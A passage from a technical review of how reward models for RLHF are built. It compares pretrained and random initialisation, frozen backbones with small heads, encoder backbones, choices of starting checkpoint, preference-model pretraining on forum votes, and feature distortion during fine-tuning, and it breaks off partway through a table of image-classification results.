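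The direct way to measure how much pretraining contributes would be to train two reward models with the same architecture on the same comparisons, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Nobody seems to have published this experiment at modern scale, and without it the gain from pretraining can't be quantified. Researchers may be reluctant to spend computing time on a randomly initialised network that will presumably do badly.

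Published comparisons are between different pretrained starting points. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports similar results from starting with plain GPT-3, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-3 after training on public language datasets. A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), calls initialisation critical to a reward model's performance, but the options it describes are also all pretrained models.

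The InstructGPT paper reports that reward models with 6 billion parameters trained stably across a wide range of learning rates, and that changing the rate by up to 50% made little difference. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss but were less stable. Training for more than one pass over the data quickly led to overfitting. Starting from pretrained weights therefore doesn't guarantee stable training, and a larger pretrained model can be harder to convert into a reward model than a smaller one.

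*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares pretrained weights with random ones in a neighbouring field. It describes LaMo, a policy built on GPT-2 that learns to choose actions from recorded experience. The comparison model replaces LaMo's pretrained transformer layers with randomly initialised ones, which are likewise frozen and adapted with LoRA. The pretrained version did noticeably better, but the random version still beat the baseline, a smaller network called the Decision Transformer. Part of LaMo's advantage therefore came from its size and the way it was adapted. The gap between pretrained and random weights would probably be wider for a reward model, because ranking text depends much more directly on knowledge of language than choosing actions does.

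Ranking accuracy alone might also understate the contribution of the starting weights. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) adds a pretraining stage specifically for reward models, in which the network learns to tell policies apart. Without this stage, the reward models remained competitive at ranking preference pairs, but policies trained against them were substantially worse. This experiment tests an additional kind of pretraining, so it does not show what ordinary text prediction contributes, but it suggests that a comparison of random and pretrained starting weights should train policies against both reward models as well as measure their accuracy.

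### What a small head can read from frozen features

Another way to find out what the backbone already knows is to freeze it, as ArmoRM does, and train only a small head.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach with very little data. Their reward model uses the hidden state of the last token at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google. A ready-made sparse autoencoder breaks the hidden state into features, each with its own direction in the space of hidden states. They picked the 128 features that were active more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite tendency. Projecting the hidden state onto these 256 directions gives 256 numbers, which a small network with 512 hidden units turns into a score.

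This network has about 0.13 million trainable parameters, at most about 0.3% as many as the rival reward models. Those models, including the one from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, adapted the backbone with LoRA and had between 39 and 108 million trainable parameters. All the models learned from 1,000 labelled samples per task. SparseRM ranked 94.4% of test pairs correctly on a safety dataset, 90.2% on attempts to provoke harmful answers, and 93.6% on truthfulness. It was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of its rivals on the two safety tasks.

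The sparse autoencoder contributes little to this result. With random directions in place of the selected ones, accuracy was still 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. A head trained on the whole hidden state did as well as SparseRM or slightly better, at 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%. Information about the preferred response seems to be spread widely through the hidden state, so a head can use it without specially selected features. Random directions may work because the formula for the reward update depends only on the inner products between hidden states, and projecting onto enough random directions roughly preserves these products.

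SparseRM is weaker evidence about what pretraining contributes. Gemma-2-9B-it had already been instruction-tuned, and developers usually train such models on preferences as well, so some of the information SparseRM uses may come from that later training. The test pairs also came from the same datasets as the training pairs, and a training set of 1,000 samples favours a small head over a reward model with tens of millions of trainable parameters.

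Liu and colleagues do claim that the sparse features work better on unfamiliar text. They used each reward model to filter pairs of responses the policy had written, then trained the policy on the remaining pairs. On the safety dataset, the resulting policy scored 79.9 with SparseRM, 78.7 with the head on the whole hidden state, and 78.1 with no reward model. They attribute the difference to their finding that the policy's responses resembled the training data more closely along the selected directions than in the full hidden state. But the gaps between the two reward models were only 0.3 to 1.2 points across the three tasks, and each figure is the best of five rounds of training.

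The advantage of a small head shrinks as the number of labels grows. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained decision-tree models and small networks with fewer than 0.6 million parameters on frozen hidden states from Gemma-2B. They compared these with reward models trained from GPT-2 and, with LoRA, from Gemma-2B itself. They used 500 to 10,000 training pairs labeled by an existing reward model, and corrupted between about 5% and 45% of the labels to imitate careless annotators.

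On harmlessness prompts, the small models matched the reward models made from whole language models throughout. On helpfulness, they did at least as well when labels were few or unreliable, but adapting Gemma-2B worked better overall and gained more from additional and cleaner labels. Judging helpfulness apparently requires features that the frozen hidden states don't offer in usable form but that the backbone can learn from good enough data. The small models also beat the reward model made from GPT-2 in every setting, so the larger language model's pretraining evidently helped more than being able to train a weaker model.

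Li and colleagues found a similar dependence on the type of comparison in models that process images. Their main training set needed no human judgments. They took captions from the web, altered a single fact in each, such as changing a red fence to a blue one, and trained the head to score the original above the altered copy. On these pairs, a head on a frozen backbone did as well as fine-tuning the whole network. But on 15,000 pairs from a curated preference dataset, unfreezing the backbone raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, to 61.3%. A frozen backbone is enough when its hidden states already encode the relevant difference, as they do for the colour of a fence, but preferences that mix several qualities may require the backbone to change.

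The head can also read from a layer below the last. Li and colleagues tested every layer, and the last was never the best. The best layer was 4 layers below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model, 6 below in the 4-billion model, and 12 below in the 8- and 32-billion models. In the 4-billion model, moving to the best layer gained 5.8 points. The top layers prepare to predict the next token, which may push out information about the response as a whole. The choice of layer matters most when the backbone can't adapt to the head. In Skywork's reward model, where the backbone could adapt to a head at the top, the reward gap that Nadaf traced formed near the top.

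Even at its best layer, a linear head fails to extract some of the useful information in the backbone. When the team prompted the backbone, without further training, to compare responses in words, it scored 64.6% on a benchmark where the head scored 59.9%. The head uses much less compute, since it needs only one pass through the network per response and generates no text.

Frozen features also make training more stable. With a quadratic penalty on the head's weights, the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum that gradient descent can reach from any starting point. Li and colleagues' optimiser doesn't minimise exactly this loss, so they tested 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and a scaling factor in the loss. Every combination ranked at least 99.5% of pairs correctly on data like the training set, and choosing between them changed the benchmark score by 0.03 percentage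 points. Sun and colleagues also found much less variation between runs with frozen features than with trained language models. The sensitivity to seeds and learning rates that Stiennon and colleagues had to work around therefore seems to come largely from training the backbone.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) keeps the backbone frozen while the policy trains and updates only the head. The reason is that the backbone has learned from a vast amount of text, whereas the head's weights depend entirely on the preference data. Updating only the head also takes far less compute than retraining the whole reward model. The paper cites earlier work on other neural networks in which retraining only the last layer on a small dataset greatly improved robustness.

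### Whether the source has to be a generator

The hidden states in the formula need not come from a model that writes text. An encoder such as BERT learns by filling in masked words, and each position can use the text on both sides. Encoders are poor at writing long passages but have long been the standard choice for classifying text, a task that resembles scoring a response.

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) built reward models from ModernBERT, a recent encoder with 150 or 400 million parameters. The usual method, adding a new classification head on the hidden states, gave disappointing results. Pan had more success keeping the encoder's word-prediction layer and writing the comparison as a sentence to complete. The input contains an instruction and both responses, numbered 0 and 1, and ends with a sentence identifying the better response, with its number masked for the model to fill in.

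Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, as well as an all-in-one model on the combined data. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with its two chat sections merged:

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| ModernBERT specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
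| ModernBERT all-in-one | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | undisclosed | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The larger reasoning specialist slightly outscored a reward model 175 times its size. It used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the magnitude and direction of the weights separately. Pan interprets the result as a sign that the encoder already had much of the necessary ability. The encoder was weak at chat, probably partly because it had seen little dialogue before, unlike instruction-tuned generators. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations raised its chat score to 83.9.

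Pan acknowledges that the comparison favors the small models. They see both responses at once, while RewardBench normally has a reward model score each response separately. The three specialists also total 1.2 billion parameters, and someone has to choose which one to use. The all-in-one model scored more than 10 points lower overall, and averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good generalist. A further obstacle for RLHF is that the model outputs a choice between two responses, so it cannot produce the individual scores that PPO requires.

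Encoders can supply such a score in some settings. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) presents PrefBERT, a scorer with 150 million parameters trained on ratings from 1 to 5. A linear layer and a sigmoid turn its hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, which serves directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. However, PrefBERT compares each response with a reference answer, which is easier than judging the response alone and works only where someone has written a reference. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) instead uses a head that combines the encoder's hidden state with explicit features of the response.

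None of these results isolates the effect of the encoder, because the models they compare differ in size, data and training method. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed those differences for language models in general by training pairs of encoders and decoders (models that generate text from left to right) on the same data of up to 2 trillion tokens, at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Within a pair, only the attention pattern and the training objective differ.

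On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. The 400-million encoder also beat the 1-billion decoder. Training a decoder to predict masked words for another 50 billion tokens did not close the gap. Decoders did better on most generative tasks, and their lead grew with model size. For some judgments about text, a model pretrained to generate text is therefore a worse starting point than an encoder of the same size.

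MNLI resembles reward modelling in that the model reads a whole text and produces one output, but it requires little of the factual knowledge or mathematics that rating a chatbot's answers can involve. Weller and colleagues don't report a reward-model test, and there seems to be no published comparison of reward models built from encoders and decoders of matched size and training. Running one with their trained pairs would take fairly little compute.

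Next-token prediction and masked-word prediction can also complement each other. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that encoders of about 150 and 350 million parameters benefit from a phase of next-token prediction before they return to predicting masked words. Weller and colleagues discuss another group's finding that encoders are usually better when their training starts with next-token prediction. They suspect that this holds mainly for short training runs of around 100 billion tokens, because a decoder learns from every token and an encoder only from the masked ones.

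For most developers, the choice of backbone depends largely on which models exist. Weller and colleagues think an encoder with 3 billion parameters would probably beat the decoders of 7 billion or more that lead the rankings for text retrieval and classification. But large encoders are scarce, and the largest in their own suite has 1 billion parameters. A developer who wants a backbone of 8 or 70 billion parameters has little choice but to copy the weights of a generative model.

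## Which checkpoint to start from

A developer can build a reward model from many language models of about 8 billion parameters, most of which come in several versions. A chatbot begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its makers then fine-tune it on example responses and usually train it further on preferences or with reinforcement learning. Some publish the weights after every stage, and a reward model can start from any of these saved versions, called checkpoints. The conversion takes about the same resources each time, but the resulting reward models can differ by more than ten points on standard tests.

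### OpenAI's choices for InstructGPT

OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT in 2022 from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, which it had already fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and yes-or-no questions. OpenAI said it chose this checkpoint mostly for historical reasons. It also said that other versions of GPT-3 worked about as well, but gave no figures.

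OpenAI chose the reward model's size more deliberately. It trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. The instability of the 175-billion-parameter reward models was also a problem for PPO, because OpenAI copied the reward model's weights into the network that predicts future reward. Running two networks of that size alongside the policy would also have taken far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

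### Forty models on one dataset

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard were built from some version of Llama 3. Ahrabian and colleagues tested how much performance developers lose by defaulting to Llama 3. They compared 40 chat models from ten publishers, ranging from 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, as starting points. They trained regression reward models on attribute ratings from HelpSteer2 and Bradley-Terry models on roughly 7,000 comparisons from the same dataset.

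For each model and each loss, they tried ten learning rates and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. A single learning rate for all 40 would have favoured the models it suited. The search took about 4,500 GPU-hours.

The team sorted the models into three size groups and compared the best in each group with the Llama model. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench:

| Size group | Llama model | Bradley-Terry: Llama | Bradley-Terry: best | Ratings: Llama | Ratings: best |
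|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 55.6 | 69.9 (Gemma-2-2B) | 67.8 | 78.6 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |
| 3B to 6B | Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9 | 70.5 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 77.7 | 80.8 (Qwen2.5-3B) |
| Over 6B | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 | 76.1 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 83.2 | 88.1 (Gemma-2-9B) |

The headline gain of up to 14% is in percentage points, from 55.6 to 69.9. It also overstates Gemma-2-2B's advantage, since that model has about twice as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B. The middle group gives a fairer comparison because Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B are almost the same size. Qwen still leads there by 13.6 points with the Bradley-Terry loss, but by only 3.1 points with ratings.

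Changing the loss can also change how the models rank. Falcon3-10B scored 85.9 when trained on ratings, third among all 40 models. With the Bradley-Terry loss it scored 57.7, below a Qwen model with about one-twentieth of its parameters. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss, and one of their 7-billion-parameter Mistral models scored only 54.5, barely better than guessing.

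The Bradley-Terry runs were also very short, at about 110 updates for one pass over 7,000 comparisons, with 64 comparisons per update. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) used the same loss on comparisons from HelpSteer2 for at least two passes. Its reward model, made from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged about 89 across the four sections of RewardBench, compared with 76.1 for the Qwen2.5-7B model in the table. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because *WorldPM* adjusted its scores for length and formatting, but the 13-point gap suggests that many of the 40 models could have done better with longer training. Their Bradley-Terry ranking may partly reflect how quickly each model adapts rather than how good a reward model it can become.

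### Base model or finished chatbot

To compare training stages, Ahrabian and colleagues used Tulu 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint after every stage. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning of Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths problems.

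The team added two other descendants of the same base model, Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Hermes 3, which has gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With ratings as the training data, the resulting reward models scored as follows on RewardBench:

| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Tricky chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
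| Tulu 3 after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 final | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the average by 11.3 points, or 15.5% of the base model's score. Almost all of the gain came from safety and tricky chat. The researchers attribute it to the many examples of safe behaviour and complex conversation in the fine-tuning data.

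The later stages of Tulu 3 then lowered the average by 3 to 5%. Reasoning fell the most, and the final model ended up slightly below the base model. This surprised the researchers, because the last stage trains the model on maths. They note that 69% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs test code, and suggest that training towards human preferences may weaken other abilities. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had also trained on preferences, scored only a point below the SFT checkpoint, so the drop may come more from how Tulu 3 carried out these stages than from preference training in general.

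Malik and colleagues compared nearly the same checkpoints while building RewardBench 2. They used the Bradley-Terry loss and far more data, combining 270,000 comparisons from the Tulu project, which GPT-4o had judged, with 80,000 from Skywork. That is about fifty times as many comparisons as in HelpSteer2. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes, and reported the best reward model for each starting checkpoint:

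| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 8B after SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 8B after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 8B after RL | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
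| Llama 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 7B base | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Focus tests whether the reward model prefers a response that stays on topic. Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns extra credit if it scores the right answers close together.

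Both studies found the base model to be the worst starting point in the Llama family, and the second study found the same for Qwen. For Llama, switching from base to Instruct gained 7.9 points. Moving from Llama 8B Instruct to Llama 70B Instruct gained 3.3 points, although Malik and colleagues tuned the larger models less. A developer with a base model can therefore probably gain more by switching to its instruction-tuned version than by moving to a base model several times the size.

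Much of the average gain comes from Ties, which has only 102 prompts but accounts for nearly half of Llama's 7.9 points and more than half of Qwen's 5.1. In maths, Llama Instruct scores just half a point above its base model, and Tulu after SFT scores 3.3 points below that base model. The choice of family matters more in maths, since even Qwen's base model beats every Llama descendant in the table. Differences of a few points within one domain need caution. The maths section has 183 prompts, so the 4.9 points Tulu gains there between SFT and DPO amount to nine questions.

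The two studies disagree about the stages after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tulu's SFT checkpoint led clearly in the first, while in the second the three Tulu checkpoints are within half a point of each other overall. Reward models that start from the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints are better at factuality and maths than those that start from the SFT checkpoint, but worse at safety and focus. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model inherits specific abilities from its starting checkpoint. Their data mostly fit this conclusion, but a fair test would need several runs per checkpoint, since each row gives only the best of the reward models they trained.

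The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. A reward model trained on 350,000 comparisons has more opportunity to learn whatever its starting checkpoint lacks. When Malik and colleagues trained on each of their two sources separately, the SFT checkpoint scored slightly higher than the later ones, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points, but it fell slightly behind when they combined the sources. All these differences are small enough to be noise, but their direction fits the idea that later training stages do less harm when comparisons are plentiful.

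Other differences between the studies could matter as much. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 test different things. Code makes up a large part of the reasoning section in RewardBench but has no section of its own in RewardBench 2, and Tulu's losses in the first study were largest in reasoning. The training loss also affects how the checkpoints rank. In the first study's Bradley-Terry runs, Llama Instruct scored 68.7 and Tulu after SFT only 62.1. That agrees with Malik and colleagues, who used the same training loss and also found Llama Instruct ahead, but it contradicts the first study's results with ratings.

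InstructGPT is the exception, since OpenAI saw little difference between starting from plain GPT-3 and from a fine-tuned version. OpenAI may have tested its reward models on comparisons like those in their training data, whereas both later studies used benchmarks with unfamiliar prompts and responses. A reward model built from a weaker checkpoint can do as well on familiar comparisons and still generalise worse. This is a guess, as nobody seems to have repeated OpenAI's comparison with both kinds of test. The chatbots of 2024 had also been fine-tuned much more heavily than any model OpenAI had in 2022.

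### How much the training recipe matters

The learning rate and the number of passes can outweigh the starting checkpoint. Malik and colleagues varied both for Tulu after SFT, using only the Tulu comparisons, and got these average scores on RewardBench 2:

| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
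| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The best and worst settings are 13.7 points apart, more than the gap between Llama's base and Instruct models. At the highest learning rate, every extra pass over the data made the reward model worse, much as OpenAI found with InstructGPT. At the two lower rates, a second pass helped. Eight of the 18 best reward models, each for a different combination of checkpoint and data, had trained for two passes. Whether the old advice to stop after one pass holds seems to depend on the learning rate.

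The best model family also depends on the training recipe, so a developer can't safely assume that a family's lead on one dataset will hold on another. In the 40-model study, Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B by 7.4 points with the Bradley-Terry loss. But when Malik and colleagues trained on the Tulu comparisons alone, Llama led by 5.7 points, and on the Skywork comparisons alone, by 6. When they trained on both, Qwen led by half a point.

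The RewardBench 2 leaderboard supports this. Its top entry, at 84.1, is a reward model from Skywork's second series, made from Llama-3.1-8B. The version made from the newer Qwen3-8B scored 78.4. Malik and colleagues' best reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama checkpoint scored 72.8, about 11 points below Skywork's Llama model. Since the architecture and the base model are the same, most of that difference must come from training, chiefly the comparisons used and perhaps the exact checkpoint.

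### Choosing without training every candidate

Few developers have the budget to train 40 reward models just to pick one, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a less expensive way to predict which models would do well. For each of their 40 models, they collected scores on more than 30 common benchmarks, along with the number of parameters and pretraining tokens.

Many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with reward-model accuracy, some with a coefficient above 0.8. ANLI, a test like MNLI but with examples written to fool language models, had the highest correlation. But a high correlation across 40 models mostly reflects how easy it is to tell strong models from weak ones. Single benchmarks were less useful for choosing among the strong models, which is what a developer needs to do. The five or ten models with the highest benchmark scores were often not the five or ten that made the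 best reward models.

The team got better results by combining measures in a regression that considered all the benchmarks and set the weights of unhelpful ones to zero. Five measures remained: two coding benchmarks, a toxic-language test, an instruction-following test, and the number of parameters. The first four roughly match the contents of RewardBench. For lists of five to ten models, the regression's selections overlapped with the true top models by 18% more on average than those of the best single benchmark.

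That figure is probably too high. The researchers chose the regression's settings by cross-validation, testing each version on models left out of the fit, but they then fitted the final regression to all 40 models and measured the overlap on those same models. The regression may also have learned what scores well on RewardBench as much as what makes a good starting checkpoint.

The same team tried to estimate what each language model had read in pretraining, which companies rarely disclose. They took a million documents from GitHub, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and StackExchange, and measured how probable each model found the first 2,048 tokens. A model tends to give higher probability to text like its training data. Adding each model's average for each source to the regression cut the mean error from 3.2% to 1.7%. The mix of pretraining data seems to affect reward modelling in ways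 that benchmark scores don't measure, although with so few models, adding several variables could also improve the fit by chance.

A reward model's checkpoint lineage matters as well as its ranking accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the best-scoring reward models often produced worse policies if their lineage differed from the policy's.

### An extra stage of training on preferences

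A developer can make a better checkpoint instead of searching for one. Preference model pretraining adds a stage between text pretraining and the final training on careful human comparisons. In this stage, the network learns to rank responses using a large, cheap source of rough judgments.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and took the rough judgments from public forums such as StackExchange, where users vote on answers. According to Wang and colleagues, the extra stage let reward models learn more from a small number of human comparisons, and the benefit carried over to different sets of comparisons. Learning to tell good from bad also worked better than learning to rank. But the experiments used only about 5,000 human comparisons and test data of the same kind as the training data, so they couldn't show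 whether the extra stage helps on unfamiliar prompts.

*WorldPM*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, applies the same idea at a much larger scale. To make a training pair, the researchers took a StackExchange question, drew two answers at random with different vote totals (upvotes minus downvotes), and labeled the one with the higher total as chosen. They collected 15 million pairs, about 30 billion tokens, and trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them for one pass. They used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on a linear reward head.

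The choice of forum made a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on RewardBench after training on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, 77.0 after the same number from Reddit and 69.0 after the same number from Quora. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3. Since RewardBench also covers chat, safety and code, what the model learned from votes on maths answers evidently applied to other subjects too.

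During training on the 15 million pairs, the researchers tracked the loss on twelve test sets, which they sorted into three groups by result. On responses with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a fluent answer to the wrong question, the loss kept falling for all three model sizes. On questions with a verifiable answer, it fell consistently only for the 72-billion-parameter model. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests, and the middle one got worse on some. On tests of people's general preferences, more training on forum votes didn't help at any size.

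Wang and colleagues attribute part of this last failure to style. Forum users tend to prefer longer answers, and the networks learn to use length first. Early in training, one network ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more data, the second figure rose slowly while the first stayed level. As a reward model comes to rely less on length, it disagrees more often with judges who favour long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion model overtook the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more training data still brought no improvement.

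After the largest model had trained on 12.6 million pairs, its loss suddenly dropped while its gradients briefly spiked. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany", in which the model found a more general way to represent preferences. But they describe it for only one run, and a sudden drop in loss doesn't by itself show that the model learned a more general representation.

For a developer with limited data, the important test is what happens after fine-tuning on human comparisons. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion models on three preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. This table averages their scores over 18 tests of ranking accuracy:

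| Fine-tuning data | 7B without | 7B with | 72B without | 72B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

With the forum stage, 7,000 comparisons gave the 7-billion model almost the same average as 800,000 comparisons without it. The 72-billion model came within a point. This is a large reduction in labelled data, but the exact ratio means little because the three datasets differ in quality and subject as well as size. Trained annotators produced HelpSteer2 under strict quality control, so each of its comparisons may be more useful.

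The benefit shrinks as labelled data grows, and it almost disappears for the 72-billion-parameter model with 800,000 comparisons. It also varies by task. With HelpSteer2, the 72-billion model gained 8.6 points on one code test and 7.2 on a maths test, but its results on safety tests barely changed. With the two larger datasets, it became slightly worse at recognising harmless responses.

These experiments don't show why the forum stage works. The models without it weren't trained on the 30 billion tokens of StackExchange text used in that stage, so the gain could come from learning to rank answers or from training on more technical text. Training a third set of models to predict the next token on the same text would separate the two effects. Learning to rank is the more likely cause, because Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably already included much of StackExchange.

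The gain carried through to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on private comparisons, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The policy trained with the forum-stage reward model scored higher than the other on the team's internal benchmarks, by 7.9 points on coding, 5.0 on following instructions and 4.6 on creative writing. The difference was only 2.3 points on maths and 1.1 on open questions, and the two policies scored almost the same on the public benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The internal benchmarks rely on an AI judge, and outsiders can't check them.

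An extra stage can also use data other than forum votes. POLAR, the extra stage in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, teaches the network to tell policies apart and requires no judgments of quality. It mattered more for the final policies than for ranking accuracy, so the averages in the table above may understate what an extra stage contributes.

Forum votes bring the largest gains in maths and code, where developers need a reward model least because a program can often check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that reward models remain indispensable for judgments without a clear rule, such as the quality of a piece of writing. For these judgments, they expect better annotation to help more than additional forum data.

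## How fine-tuning can damage the pretrained features

Training on comparisons usually changes the weights of the whole network, including the backbone. These changes help the reward model fit its training pairs, but they can damage hidden states that the model would need for unfamiliar prompts. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan et al., 2022) calls this feature distortion and demonstrates it in image classifiers. There is much less evidence for reward models, and most of it comes from one paper.

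### How the damage arises

Kumar and colleagues analysed a network with two linear layers. The first layer, a matrix B, plays the part of the backbone and turns an input x into features Bx. The second layer is a head v, so the output is v · Bx. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the correct outputs in Y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the backbone is

$$\nabla_B \mathcal{L} = 2\, v \,(X B^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

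The factor v on the left means the errors reach the backbone through the head, so if the head is random, the features move in random directions. The factor X on the right means the update combines only training inputs. For any direction u orthogonal to every training input, Xu is zero, so the features Bu never change. Training therefore changes the features of inputs like the training data and leaves other features unchanged, but the same head has to work for both sets of features.

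A small example shows the effect. Suppose the correct output is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and pretraining has found the perfect feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The right head is then 5. In all the training data x₂ is 0, so the network sees only inputs such as (1, 0), with a correct output of 3. Gradient descent with very small steps ends as follows:

| What trains | Starting head | Final head | Final feature | Output for (1, 0), correct: 3 | Output for (0, 1), correct: 4 |
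|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | any | 5 | 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 3 | 4 |
| Both layers | 0 | 1.68 | 1.78x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 3 | 1.34 |
| Both layers | 1 | 1.83 | 1.64x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 3 | 1.46 |
| Both layers | −1 | −1.83 | −1.64x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 3 | −1.46 |
| Both layers | 5 | 5 | 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 3 | 4 |

Every version fits the training data perfectly. When both layers train from a poor head, training fits the data partly by stretching the backbone's feature along x₁, so the head ends well below 5 and the output for (0, 1) is too small. With a starting head of −1, the feature along x₁ and the output for (0, 1) both change sign.

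Starting the head at zero protects the backbone for only one step, after which the two layers change together. Kumar and colleagues' main theorem, which covers both random and zero heads, gives a lower bound on the error outside the training data. This bound grows with the distance between the starting head and the right one. It holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help. A low learning rate doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes infinitely small steps.

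To limit this damage, as the last row of the table suggests, Kumar and colleagues first train the head on the frozen backbone, then train both together. They prove that if the pretrained features are perfect, this order keeps the error outside the training data at zero throughout fine-tuning.

A reward model would probably get only part of this protection. In the example, the trained head leaves no error, so the backbone receives no gradient. A reward model's backbone would still receive some, because the Bradley-Terry loss never quite reaches zero and disagreements among labelers keep it well above zero. Training the head first would at least avoid computing the early backbone updates through an untrained head.

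### The results on images

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten shifts between training and test images. In one, the classifier learned from sketches and then had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, it learned from satellite images of North America and faced images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
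|---|---|---|
| Train everything from a new head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

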